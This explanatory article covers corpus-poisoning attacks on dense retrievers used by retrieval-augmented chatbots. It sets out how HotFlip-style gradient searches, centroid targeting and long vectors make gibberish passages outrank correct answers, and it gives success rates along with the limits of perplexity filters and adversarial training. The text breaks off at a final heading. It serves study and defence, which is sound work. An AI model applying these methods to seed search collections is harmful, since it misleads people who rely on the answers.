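# Why Unreadable Text Can Rank First in Dense Retrieval, and Whether Perplexity or Readability Filters Catch It

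## How dense retrievers score text and how fluency is measured

A dense retriever is a search model that converts queries and passages into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how well their numbers match the query's. Search engines use these models, as do chatbots that look things up before answering. The ranking usually agrees with human judgments of relevance, but researchers can make it fail on purpose. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a passage for a group of basketball questions, including what an NBA rookie is and when Dell Curry retired. Part of it reads "rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk parades". A fan may recognize a famous player and team in it, but nobody could learn from it when Curry retired. Yet a single passage of this kind, added to a collection of 2.7 million,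 reached the top 20 results for 84% of test questions on the most vulnerable retriever.

It is odd that a dense retriever would rank gibberish first, because it is trained to learn which pieces of text belong together. A person can see at a glance that the passage is gibberish, and a program might be able to do the same, which suggests an easy remedy. Why the retriever ranks the passage first, and whether a filter would catch it, depend on exactly what each of them measures.

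### From words to a score

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The string "draftity" in the basketball passage is most likely the token for "draft" followed by a word ending. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) point out in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that different token lists can produce the same string, so when an attacker composes a list of tokens and publishes it as text, the retriever's tokenizer may cut that text into different tokens.

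An encoder, which is a neural network, then turns the tokens into a single vector, the text's embedding. The standard design has one encoder for queries and one for passages. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes DPR, which uses two copies of the language model BERT, each of which outputs 768 numbers. Inside the network, every token has its own vector, which depends on the tokens around it, and a step called pooling reduces these vectors to one. DPR keeps the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. Contriever, which appears in much of the research on attacks, averages the vectors of all the tokens and uses the same network for queries and passages (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021, *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*). Many newer retrievers use a large language model as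 the encoder and keep the vector of the last token. These now lead the major benchmarks, according to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026).

Dense retrievers are attractive because they can match a question to a passage that uses different words. Older "sparse" methods such as BM25 count shared words and give more weight to rare ones. Karpukhin and colleagues use the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose answer is in a sentence about a "villain". A word-counting system would struggle to connect the two, but a dense retriever can place them close together. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR had a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

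Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare the two-encoder design with a network that reads query and passage together. The joint network is more accurate, but it would have to process the entire collection again for every query. With two encoders, the system computes the passage vectors once, in advance. A hundred-word passage has therefore already been reduced to a single vector when a question arrives, and the retriever compares the question only with that vector.

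The comparison itself is school mathematics. The dot product of a query vector $q$ and a passage vector $p$ multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

$$q \cdot p = \sum_i q_i p_i = \|q\|\,\|p\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\|q\|$ and $\|p\|$ are the lengths, or norms, of the vectors and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out and keeps only $\cos\theta$, which runs from −1 to 1. Some retrievers use one measure and some the other, and the choice can change the order of the results. Take a query at (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1, and three passages in a space of two dimensions:

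| Passage | Vector | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| B | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| C | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 0.18 |

Passage A's vector points in almost the same direction as the query's, so A has the higher cosine. B's vector points further away, but it is more than twice as long as A's, so B has the higher dot product. Both measures use only the vectors, so a string of unrelated words with the vector (2.4, 3.2) would rank first on either one, with a cosine of exactly 1 and a dot product of 4.0.

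To answer a query, the system sorts the passages by score and returns the first $k$ (top-k search). With millions of passages, it usually uses an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which finds the closest vectors without checking each one. Ben-Tov and Sharif print a ranking for a question about the name of Hopalong Cassidy's horse. The retriever, a version of Contriever that uses the dot product, gave a score of 1.97 to a passage that names the horse (Topper) and 4.29 to a crafted passage that opens with an insult to disabled people and then turns into word fragments. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) makes the general point that the positions of the vectors determine what the system retrieves, and relevance matters only so far as those positions reflect it.

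### What training rewards

The positions come from contrastive training. Each training example has a query $q$, a matching passage $p^+$ and a number of non-matching passages $p^-_1, \ldots, p^-_n$. Writing $s$ for the similarity score, DPR's training minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,\,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,\,p^+)} + \sum_{j} e^{s(q,\,p^-_j)}}$$

The fraction is the matching passage's share of the total. Suppose A in the table is the right answer and B and C are wrong. With dot products of 1.4, 2.6 and 0.2, A's share is about 22% and the loss is 1.53. Training adjusts the encoders to move A's vector closer to the query's and the other two farther from it. If the dot products became 3, 1 and 0, A's share would be 84% and the loss 0.17.

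Because only the comparison counts, the choice of wrong answers matters a great deal. Karpukhin and colleagues took most of theirs from the same training batch. In a batch of 128 questions, the correct passage for each question serves as a wrong answer for the other 127. They also added one harder wrong answer per question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that lacks the answer. All the passages were 100-word blocks of Wikipedia text, with tables and lists removed. Contriever's first stage of training needs no questions. Izacard and colleagues treated two random stretches of the same document as a matching pair and used stretches from other documents as the wrong answers. The documents came from Wikipedia and a web crawl.

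So ordinary training uses natural text on both sides. Contriever is a slight exception because its training deletes 10% of the tokens at random from each span of text, which may teach the network to overlook broken grammar. But neither recipe includes strings of unrelated words as wrong answers, so no part of the loss pushes their vectors away from the queries, and their positions are a by-product of learning about other text.

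### Corpus poisoning and its three aims

Corpus poisoning exploits that gap. The attacker adds crafted passages, called adversarial passages, to a searchable collection so that the retriever returns them for queries they do not answer. The retriever itself does not change, so deleting the passages ends the attack. Training data poisoning is a different attack, in which someone adds bad examples to the data a model learns from. The model then stays faulty until someone repairs or retrains it.

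Papers use these terms loosely. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, applies "data poisoning" to an attacker who publishes a web page and waits for a crawler to index it. *TRIS* (2026) separates the two attacks, as Zhong and colleagues do, and stresses that the retrieval attack needs access only to the collection. That access is easy to get for Wikipedia or Reddit but harder for a company's internal archive, and *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that many systems search a fixed collection that few people can write to.

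The strongest attacks also need the retriever's weights, because they use its gradients to choose words. Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that it is realistic to assume attackers have the weights, since many products run on openly published retrievers. One retriever they tested had passed 300 million downloads by February 2025. The attacker they assume cannot read the collection or alter the model.

How hard the job is depends on which queries the attacker wants to catch, and Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three aims.

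- **One known query.** The attacker has the exact wording and needs a passage that sits close to a single point. They call this attacker "Knows All".
- **Queries on one subject.** The attacker wants to reach anyone who asks about, say, Harry Potter, without knowing how they will phrase it. In the experiments this "Knows What" attacker saw half of the real queries on a subject, and the other half served as the test.
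- **Any query.** The attacker has a broad sample of queries and hopes to catch unseen ones on every topic. The label is "Knows (Almost) Nothing".

The second aim is closest to ordinary search-engine manipulation, where the message and the audience share a topic. The basketball passage belongs to the third aim, although it looks like an example of the second. Zhong and colleagues wanted their passages to be retrieved for all kinds of questions, so they grouped a large sample of questions into clusters of similar ones, including one about basketball, and made one passage for each cluster.

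The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage appears in the top $k$ results. If that happens for 300 queries out of 1,000 at $k = 20$, the rate is 30%. The rate is hard to interpret without $k$. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added 100 crafted passages to a collection of 8.8 million and tested the retriever E5 on queries of all kinds, at least one crafted passage made the top 10 for about 10% of the queries and the top 100 for 56%. Success guarantees that a crafted passage ranks first only when $k = 1$. Research on chatbots sometimes uses the same name for the share of questions to which the chatbot gives the attacker's answer.

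### Who reads the results

A person would spot the basketball passage on a page of search results, but retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) removes that safeguard. In the basic version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, a retriever fetches the top $k$ passages, the system adds them to a prompt with the user's question, and a large language model writes the answer that the user sees. Some systems add citations, but these help only people who follow them, and few seem to. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 adults in the United States. They clicked a link inside Google's AI-written summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one, according to the passage from Pew quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. Clicks are a rough measure of reading, and some users may glance at a source without opening it. Still,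 in many RAG systems only another model processes the retrieved passages, so anything that catches gibberish will probably have to be software.

### Perplexity, fluency and readability

The obvious candidate is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Such a model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. Since longer texts always come out less probable, the measure corrects for length. For a text of $N$ tokens, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, define it as

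$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

Their worked example is the text "red red red red blue". If a model assigns red, blue and green a probability of 1/3 each at every step, the text's perplexity is 3. A second model assigns red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each. Under this model, the text has a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.041, and a perplexity of 1.89. Some papers instead report the average log-likelihood per token, which is the negative logarithm of perplexity.

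Perplexity depends on both the text and the model used to score it. On one set of *Wall Street Journal* articles, Jurafsky and Martin's simplest model, which ignores context, had a perplexity of 962, while one that uses the two preceding words had 109. A filter's perplexity threshold is therefore meaningful only if the model is specified.

Perplexity is also a geometric average over the whole passage, so a stretch of normal prose can partly hide the strangeness of what follows it. If every token in a passage has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Adding an equally long stretch of tokens at 1 in 1,000 each raises it to 100, whereas an ordinary average of 10 and 1,000 would be about 500.

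Perplexity is sensitive to word order. Jurafsky and Martin shuffle the words of a sentence about noticing three guys on a sidewalk, and the shuffled version is far less probable. Perplexity therefore looks promising against text like the basketball passage, but it measures predictability, and a predictable text can still make no sense. Fluency, in the narrow sense that a filter can compute, is low perplexity under a stated language model. Readability is whether a person, or a model asked to judge as one, can make sense of the text.

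Perplexity does not always match how easily people can understand a text. When Ben-Tov and Sharif made their attack favour low perplexity as well as similarity, it produced a passage about Harry Potter containing the sentence "He has just been learning how to fly and fly people." Each word follows plausibly from the last, but the passage as a whole makes no sense. Jurafsky and Martin quote tweets in African American English and Nigerian Pidgin whose word patterns differ a good deal from mainstream American English. People who speak those varieties read them easily, but a model trained on newspapers would assign them high perplexity, and a strict perplexity filter could remove them along with the gibberish.

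## What theory predicts: the similarity score does not require grammar

Neither the dot product nor cosine similarity includes a term for grammar or perplexity, so an attacker seeking the highest score can use any token sequence the encoder accepts, and very few of those sequences are sentences.

### The attacker's problem

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) treats an adversarial passage $a$ simply as a sequence of tokens. If the passage has $L$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$, and the attacker wants it to be similar to a set of queries $Q$, the best possible passage is

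$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in V^L} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} s(q, a)$$

where $V^L$ is the set of all lists of $L$ tokens. Now suppose the attacker also wants the passage to look normal, and accepts only lists from a smaller set $F$ whose perplexity is below some limit. Writing $S(a)$ for the average similarity above,

$$\max_{a \in F} S(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in V^L} S(a)$$

An attacker who ignores the fluency requirement can still use the best passage in $F$, so the requirement can only lower the best score or leave it unchanged. The same is true of any other requirement, such as opening with a particular message.

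Requiring a passage to be readable does not always lower the highest similarity score it can reach. If a retriever uses the same encoder for queries and passages, a passage that merely repeats the query has a cosine of exactly 1 with it, which is the maximum. The passage is readable but does not answer the query. The match is no longer exact if the retriever adds different labels to queries and passages before encoding them. This method works only when targeting one known query, because a short passage cannot repeat thousands of differently worded questions.

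The inequality also applies to the best passages that exist, and an attacker may not find them. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) ran searches with and without a fluency constraint. Their strongest unconstrained search always reached the highest similarity, but their search for natural-looking text beat a weaker unconstrained search on most tasks.

### Counting the candidates

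The inequality does not show how much similarity an attacker gives up for fluency, but counting the possible passages gives a rough idea. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas, 2025) gives the vocabulary size of BERT-based retrievers as 30,522 tokens, and *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial passages of 50 tokens. With that vocabulary and length, there are $30{,}522^{50}$ possible passages, or about $10^{224}$.

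The definition of perplexity limits how many of these passages can be fluent. A 50-token text with a perplexity of 30 has a probability of $30^{-50}$ under the language model. The probabilities of all 50-token texts add up to 1, so at most $30^{50}$ of them, or about $10^{74}$, can have a perplexity of 30 or less. This assumes that the language model uses the same tokens as the retriever. At most one passage in $10^{150}$ is that fluent. The limit of 30 is arbitrary, but even a limit of 100 admits at most one in $10^{124}$.

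Fluent passages make up such a small fraction of the space that a search guided only by similarity is extremely unlikely to end at one unless the retriever favors fluent text. But if only one in $10^{60}$ of the $10^{74}$ fluent passages scored high enough to rank first, there would still be $10^{14}$ of them. Readable passages with undeserved high scores may therefore well exist too, although this count doesn't help find them.

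We can estimate the trade-off with a deliberately crude model in which an encoder scatters passages at random, evenly over all directions in a 768-dimensional space. The best of $10^{224}$ passages would then have a cosine of about 0.86 with a given query, and the best of $10^{74}$ fluent passages about 0.59. Real encoders behave very differently. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared toxic statements with unrelated search queries on the retriever E5, the average cosine was 0.69, higher than the crude model's estimate for even the best fluent passage.

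The counting argument is a heuristic, not a proof. It counts all passages, but only the high-scoring ones matter to an attacker, and a retriever could in principle give high scores only to fluent text. If a retriever gave the lowest possible score to anything with a perplexity above 30, the counts would be the same, but every top result would be fluent. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee readability, so some of the $10^{74}$ low-perplexity passages are nonsense.

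The argument requires similarity to be largely independent of fluency, which only experiments can establish. One reason to expect this is that Wang and colleagues report that rearranging the tokens of a sentence, or even reversing them, barely changed its similarity to the original. Fifty different tokens have about $3 \times 10^{64}$ possible orders. If a retriever gave them all roughly the same score, every readable passage near the top would have a vast number of unreadable reorderings that scored about as high.

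### Matching many queries at once

An attacker who targets many queries with a single passage has to compromise between them. For the dot product, Wang and colleagues show that the compromise has a simple form. With $n$ queries $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ and a passage vector $a$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \cdot a \;=\; a \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) \;=\; a \cdot m$$

The vector $m$ is the query centroid, the average of the query embeddings. The attacker's only target, regardless of the number of queries, is a text whose vector points along $m$. The same is true of cosine similarity when all vectors have length 1.

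How well such a passage does depends on how similar the queries are to one another. Take $n$ query vectors of length 1, and let $c$ be the average cosine between two different queries. The squared length of the centroid is the average over all pairs, including each query paired with itself:

$$\|m\|^2 = \frac{n + n(n-1)c}{n^2} = c + \frac{1-c}{n}$$

A vector of length 1 along the centroid is $m/\|m\|$, and its average cosine with the queries is $m \cdot m/\|m\| = \|m\|$. So

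$$\text{average cosine} = \sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{n}}$$

No other vector of length 1 can do better, because $a \cdot m$ is largest when $a$ and $m$ point the same way.

| Average cosine between queries | 4 queries | 100 queries | Very many queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When $c = 0.25$, a passage at the centroid of a large query set has an average cosine of 0.5 with the queries, twice the average between two random queries. When $c = 0.64$, the passage's average cosine is 0.8. Queries on one subject have a higher $c$ than queries on mixed subjects, so they are easier to target. Clustering a mixed set, as Zhong and colleagues did, raises $c$ within each cluster. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best way to divide the queries is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. They use a standard clustering algorithm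 instead.

But a high average does not guarantee success. To appear in the top $k$ for a query, the passage must beat the legitimate passage in $k$-th place. Suppose that takes a cosine of 0.7 on each of two queries. A crafted passage with cosines of 0.65 and 0.65 fails on both, while one with 0.75 and 0.35 succeeds on the first, despite a lower average. Ben-Tov and Sharif aim for the average because their attacker cannot read the collection and so does not know what scores to beat. The average seems to be a good substitute, since the attack's success rate on unseen queries rose as it improved a passage's average similarity.

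A crafted passage has to outscore other passages, which also complicates comparisons between retrievers. Going from $c = 0.25$ to $c = 0.64$ raises the centroid passage's score from 0.5 to 0.8, but if a retriever maps all text to a narrow cone of directions, legitimate passages score higher too. Suppose the tenth-best legitimate passage has a cosine of 0.45 on a retriever with widely spread vectors and 0.85 on one with a narrow cone. The crafted passage then makes the top 10 on the first and misses it on the second. Ben-Tov and Sharif's toxic statements had an average cosine with the queries of 0.69 on E5 and 0.02 on MiniLM, but without a crafted addition they never reached the top 10 on either. Because ranking depends on the margin over competing passages, a narrow cone could help or hurt the attacker, although the attacks in that study tended to do better on retrievers with narrower cones.

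The lack of vectors near the centre of a collection may shift the margin in the attacker's favour. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, found almost no stored vectors there or near the centres of the collection's clusters. The formula above shows how this can happen. In a large set with $c = 0.25$, a typical vector is about 60° from the centroid, while two typical vectors are about 76° apart. The centroid is therefore closer to most of the vectors than they are to each other, even though almost none are near it. When the researchers inserted vectors around the cluster centres, amounting to about 1% of the collection, these appeared in roughly 80% of top-10 results. However, they inserted the vectors directly. An attacker who can add only text must first find a text whose vector lands near a centre, and the lack of stored vectors there suggests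 that ordinary text rarely does.

### Winning by length

Under the dot product, the attacker can also make the vector longer. The query's own length affects all passages equally, so a crafted passage $a$ outranks a legitimate passage $p$ whenever

$$\|a\| \cos\theta_a > \|p\| \cos\theta_p$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_p$ are their angles to the query. Suppose that the best legitimate passage for every query has a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.85. A crafted passage with a cosine of 0.5 loses badly at length 1, with a score of 0.5. At length 2 it scores 1.0 and wins. At length 10 it would win on any query with which its cosine is above 0.085, which is to say on queries it hardly matches at all.

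Ben-Tov and Sharif write that a vector of very large length could, in theory, be retrieved for any query. This holds only for queries less than 90° from the vector, because beyond that the dot product is negative and extra length lowers it further. If a retriever's vectors lie in a narrow cone, almost every query would qualify. An attacker can't increase the length indefinitely, because the encoder has to produce the vector from actual text. The crafted passages in Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments had unusually long vectors, but some retrievers allowed far more extra length than others, and the reason is still an open question.

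### Semantic collisions and excessive invariance

Song and colleagues call a text a *semantic collision* when a model scores it as similar to another text with an unrelated meaning. They describe collisions as the inverse of adversarial examples, in which an attacker typically changes an input so slightly that its meaning stays the same, but the model's output changes. For instance, putting dots between the letters of an insult can get it past a classifier for toxic comments. A collision has a completely different meaning but hardly changes the output. For example, one of their collisions for a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer opens with advice to pay off your mortgage.

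Computer vision researchers had already found failures of this kind. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can also run backwards. Its final layer separates the numbers that determine the label from those that describe the rest of the image. The researchers combined the label numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 labels. A gradient-based version of the attack produced much the same failure in a standard network that cannot run backwards. The researchers call this excessive invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when it should change.

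They trace the problem partly to the training loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, rewards a network for extracting enough information to predict the label, but not for taking account of everything else that a person would consider relevant. The contrastive loss that trains dense retrievers has the same form, with the matching passage in place of the correct label. This suggests why a retriever might ignore grammar. In ordinary training, the right passage and the wrong ones are all grammatical, so grammar does not help to tell them apart. BERT may have learned a good deal about grammar before it became a retriever, but the contrastive loss does little to encourage encoding that knowledge in the final vector.

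An encoder that outputs only 768 numbers could in principle still give every passage its own vector. With 32 bits for each number, there are about $10^{7{,}400}$ possible vectors, far more than the $10^{224}$ passages, so the vector's size alone does not force collisions. Some networks do lose information by design. Song and colleagues mention the rectifier, which turns every negative number into zero and can therefore give different images the same representation. But whether a particular text encoder has collisions, and whether an attacker can find them, depends on what the encoder learned.

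A follow-up paper by Jacobsen and others, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), found that image classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to changes that alter the true label but not the classifier's output. If the same happens in retrieval, training a model to overlook typos and synonyms would also make it more tolerant of nonsense.

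### Does training on natural text explain the problem?

A broader hypothesis is that ordinary training barely constrains the vectors for nonsense, because the training data includes none. If so, models trained this way should fail to reject nonsense, and adding some to the training data should help them reject it.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested both predictions on classifiers built from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They corrupted sentences in nine ways, such as shuffling the words or replacing unimportant words with random ones, and crowd workers agreed that most of the results were meaningless. The classifiers still labelled them with an average confidence above 92% on every dataset. The researchers then added an "invalid" label and trained the classifiers on both corrupted and normal sentences. The new classifiers detected between 95% and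 nearly 100% of the corrupted sentences, and their accuracy on normal sentences fell by at most two percentage points. Without this training, a cut-off on the classifier's confidence detected only 29% to 58% of the corrupted sentences.

This is good evidence that a lack of nonsense in the training data is part of the problem, at least for classifiers. The test was fairly easy, though, because the same nine methods produced the nonsense for both training and testing, and nobody had optimised it to fool the new classifier.

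Another result from the same paper counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, in which vectors for unnatural text are a matter of chance. Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers only on shuffled sentences, and these did almost as well on normal sentences as classifiers with normal training. This would be unlikely if the models handled the two kinds of text in unrelated ways, so they seem to process a shuffled sentence much as they do the original. The adversarial passage about basketball is consistent with this, since it contains relevant words such as "rookie" and "bulls" and not just random ones.

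Ordinary training, with no nonsense text in it, can also make a retriever harder to attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried a naive attack on two versions of Contriever, adding copies of the query to a toxic statement. The resulting text reached the top 10 for 96% of queries on the original version, but for 59% on a version trained further on MS MARCO, the dataset that supplied the queries. Training on queries from the same dataset, or on more plausible wrong answers, may have been enough to weaken this simple attack.

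A retriever has no "invalid" label, so the nearest equivalent is to train it with nonsense as wrong answers. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small scale, fine-tuning a retriever called SimLM with adversarial versions of 7,000 MS MARCO passages as wrong answers. Their attack then succeeded less often on all six test datasets, and ordinary retrieval did not suffer, but the average relative reduction was only 7.9%, which would lower a 50% success rate to about 46%. They count an attack as successful if the crafted passage outranks at least one relevant passage, which is often easier than reaching the top 10.

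A larger experiment gives a similar impression. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, fine-tuned a version of E5 with a penalty whenever a tampered passage scored higher than the original. Some of the tampering was crude, such as swapping or deleting words, and some used HotFlip, the standard gradient-guided method of replacing tokens. They then edited irrelevant passages step by step until they ranked first in a collection of 8.8 million.

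Without adversarial training, the HotFlip attack always succeeded, after 16.2 steps on average. Training against HotFlip raised the average to 18.4 steps, and combining several kinds of adversarial training raised it to 24.2, but the attack still succeeded every time. Tamber and colleagues warn against concluding that the training was useless, because they deliberately allowed up to 512 steps and a smaller limit would make any model look safer. Their point is fair for comparing training methods, and the retriever also became slightly better at ordinary retrieval. But eight extra steps add little work for an attacker.

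The side effect seen in vision did not clearly appear. After training against crude edits, the retriever was slightly less likely to prefer a relevant passage with an unrelated sentence inserted into it (29.5%, down from 31.2%). For rerankers, which process the query and passage together, the figure rose from 21.1% to 23.0%. But rerankers gained much more from training against HotFlip. The attack's success rate fell from 97.9% to 88.3%, and its average number of steps rose from 62 to 178. This may mean that a single vector per passage is harder to defend, but the rerankers also used a larger and newer language model.

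Neither experiment fully tests the hypothesis. Tamber and colleagues trained on natural passages altered by only one round of tampering, while Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues used thoroughly altered passages, but only a few thousand, all generated by one method. Training on more varied nonsense might work better, as it did for the classifiers. But any training set covers a tiny fraction of the $10^{224}$ possible passages, and an attacker with access to the retrained model can search the rest.

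## Experiments that search for the highest-scoring text

An attacker can start with any passage and keep changing it to raise its score. The result does not have to be the best possible passage, and no computer could score all $10^{224}$ possible passages of 50 tokens to find that one. The usual method is HotFlip, the gradient-guided token search that Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2018 to fool text classifiers. Most of the attacks on dense retrievers described below are versions of it.

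### How the search chooses words

HotFlip replaces one token at a time. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, which serves as the encoder's input for that token. Let $v_t$ be the vector of the token now in some position of the passage $a$, and $v_{t'}$ the vector of a possible replacement. The search first computes the gradient $g$ of the similarity score at that position. This is a list of numbers, one for each number in $v_t$, giving the rate at which the score would rise if that number rose slightly. The estimated score of the altered passage $a'$ is then

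$$S(a') \approx S(a) + (v_{t'} - v_t) \cdot g$$

The term $v_t \cdot g$ is the same for every replacement, so ranking the replacements takes only the dot product of each token's vector with $g$. One matrix multiplication computes these products for the whole vocabulary, which is far faster than running the encoder on 30,522 altered passages.

The estimate is rough, because a gradient describes small changes and swapping a word is a large one. The search therefore runs the encoder on the most promising replacements and keeps the one that actually scores highest. Suppose that token vectors have only two numbers, the current token's vector is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.2, 0.4):

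| Replacement | Vector | Estimated change in score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0, 2) | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Y | (3, 0) | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Z | (1, −1) | −0.4 | – |

X has the better estimate, but Y raises the score more in the exact check, so the search puts Y into the passage. Z never gets an exact check. The search then picks another position and repeats the process.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) measured how good the gradient's estimates are. The gradient ranked the best replacement token first only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, this makes the gradient very useful for shortlisting candidates. Zhong and colleagues checked 100 candidates at each of 5,000 steps, so their search ran the encoder on at most 500,000 versions of a passage.

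The search uses only the encoder's similarity score. The encoder usually began as a language model, but no step uses a language model to score the text, so the search penalizes a replacement that ruins a sentence only if it also lowers the similarity score. Zhong and colleagues started from readable text, a random passage from the collection, but nothing in the procedure kept it readable. The starting text mattered little. When they started instead from 50 copies of the mask token, a placeholder that BERT uses for hidden words, ten of the resulting passages reached the top 20 for 95.8% of test questions on Contriever, compared with 98.1% for those that began as natural text.

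### Unrelated text that outscores the right answer

Song and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2020 on four tasks that depend on judging whether two texts are related: recognising paraphrases, ranking news articles for a query, choosing the next line of a conversation and picking the sentences that best summarise an article.

The strongest search starts by treating each position as a weighted blend of all the words in the vocabulary and using gradients to adjust the weights. It then turns the blends into real words from left to right, keeping several partial texts as candidates, and repeats both stages until the score stops rising. HotFlip was the simpler baseline.

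The conversation task is the closest to dense retrieval. One of its models, a bi-encoder, converts the conversation and each possible reply into separate vectors and compares them with a dot product. Across 1,000 conversations, the correct reply scored 17.14 on average, HotFlip's text 21.20 and the stronger search's text 23.79. The stronger search's text ranked first 99.8% of the time, and HotFlip's 78.5%. In one example, a speaker mentions training as a vet and disliking it. The winning reply advertises a Canadian pharmacy and ends with "to breath as four ranger color".

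The model chose from only 20 candidate replies, so the ranks are weak evidence of how such text would do among millions of passages. The scores are more informative because the nonsense outscored even the correct reply by a wide margin. Text found by the strongest search did the same on the other three tasks.

To keep the nonsense from scoring high simply by repeating the query's words, Song and colleagues removed the query's content words from the vocabulary, along with the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to the query. They then compared the texts using BERTScore, a separate measure that matches words by their meaning in context. Correct replies averaged 0.14 on this measure and the nonsense averaged −0.31. However, the collision for the question about cannabis oil and its sellers still contains "marijuana" and "Seller", so some of the similarity may be real.

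Song and colleagues' document-retrieval test targeted Birch, which is a reranker, not a dense retriever. Birch takes 1,000 articles from a word-matching search and reorders them with a BERT model that processes the query together with each sentence. Song and colleagues inserted crafted sentences into irrelevant articles ranked between 900 and 1,000, and about half of those articles moved into the top ten. Sentences generated with HotFlip moved none into the top ten. Processing the query and text together therefore does not rule out collisions, though exploiting them here required a better search than HotFlip.

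### One passage for many questions

In all of these tests, the attacker knew the exact input. Zhong and colleagues tried something harder, which was to produce passages that would be retrieved for questions they had not seen. They ran HotFlip once for each cluster of similar training questions to produce a 50-token passage, and tested the passages on 3,452 new questions from Natural Questions.

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* reran their code in 2025. Each cell below gives the original success rate at $k = 20$, followed by the rerun's. DPR and Contriever each appear in two versions. ANCE is a retriever whose training repeatedly searches the collection for difficult wrong answers.

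| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% / 80.1% | 98.1% / 97.2% | 99.4% / 99.2% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 0.5% / 48.4% | 52.5% / 84.0% | 80.9% / 96.0% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.8% / 1.3% | 18.8% / 7.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% / 0.0% | 10.6% / 7.0% | 28.3% / 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% / 1.0% | 14.7% / 14.3% | 34.3% / 34.5% |

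The famous result that a single passage can reach the top 20 for most questions comes from attacks on Contriever. On DPR and ANCE, one passage achieves almost nothing, and even 50 don't reach the top 20 for most questions. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, Zhong and colleagues reached the top 20 for at least half of the questions on every retriever in the table.

The rerun confirms most of these results, except the second row. The researchers who reran the code suspect that the original 0.5% is a typing error, but had received no reply from Zhong and colleagues by publication. One typing error would not explain the whole discrepancy, because in the rerun the attack also succeeded much more often against this retriever with 10 and 50 passages, and on MS MARCO, where 50 passages reached 95.3% of queries instead of 34.9%. The original figures probably understate how vulnerable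 this version of Contriever is.

Chance also affects the success rate when the attack uses only one passage, so a single run could give a result far from the average. The same researchers wrote a faster version of the attack, which targets the average vector of a batch of queries instead of computing a gradient for each one. The two versions have the same goal under the dot product, by the identity in the last section. On Contriever, the faster version with one passage succeeded on 73.1% of questions on average, with a standard deviation of 19.9 percentage points over five runs. With 50 passages, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

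The faster version cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same type of graphics processor. At that rate, a single processor would take about five days to handle 500 passages, instead of 83.

### Length, fixed messages and new collections

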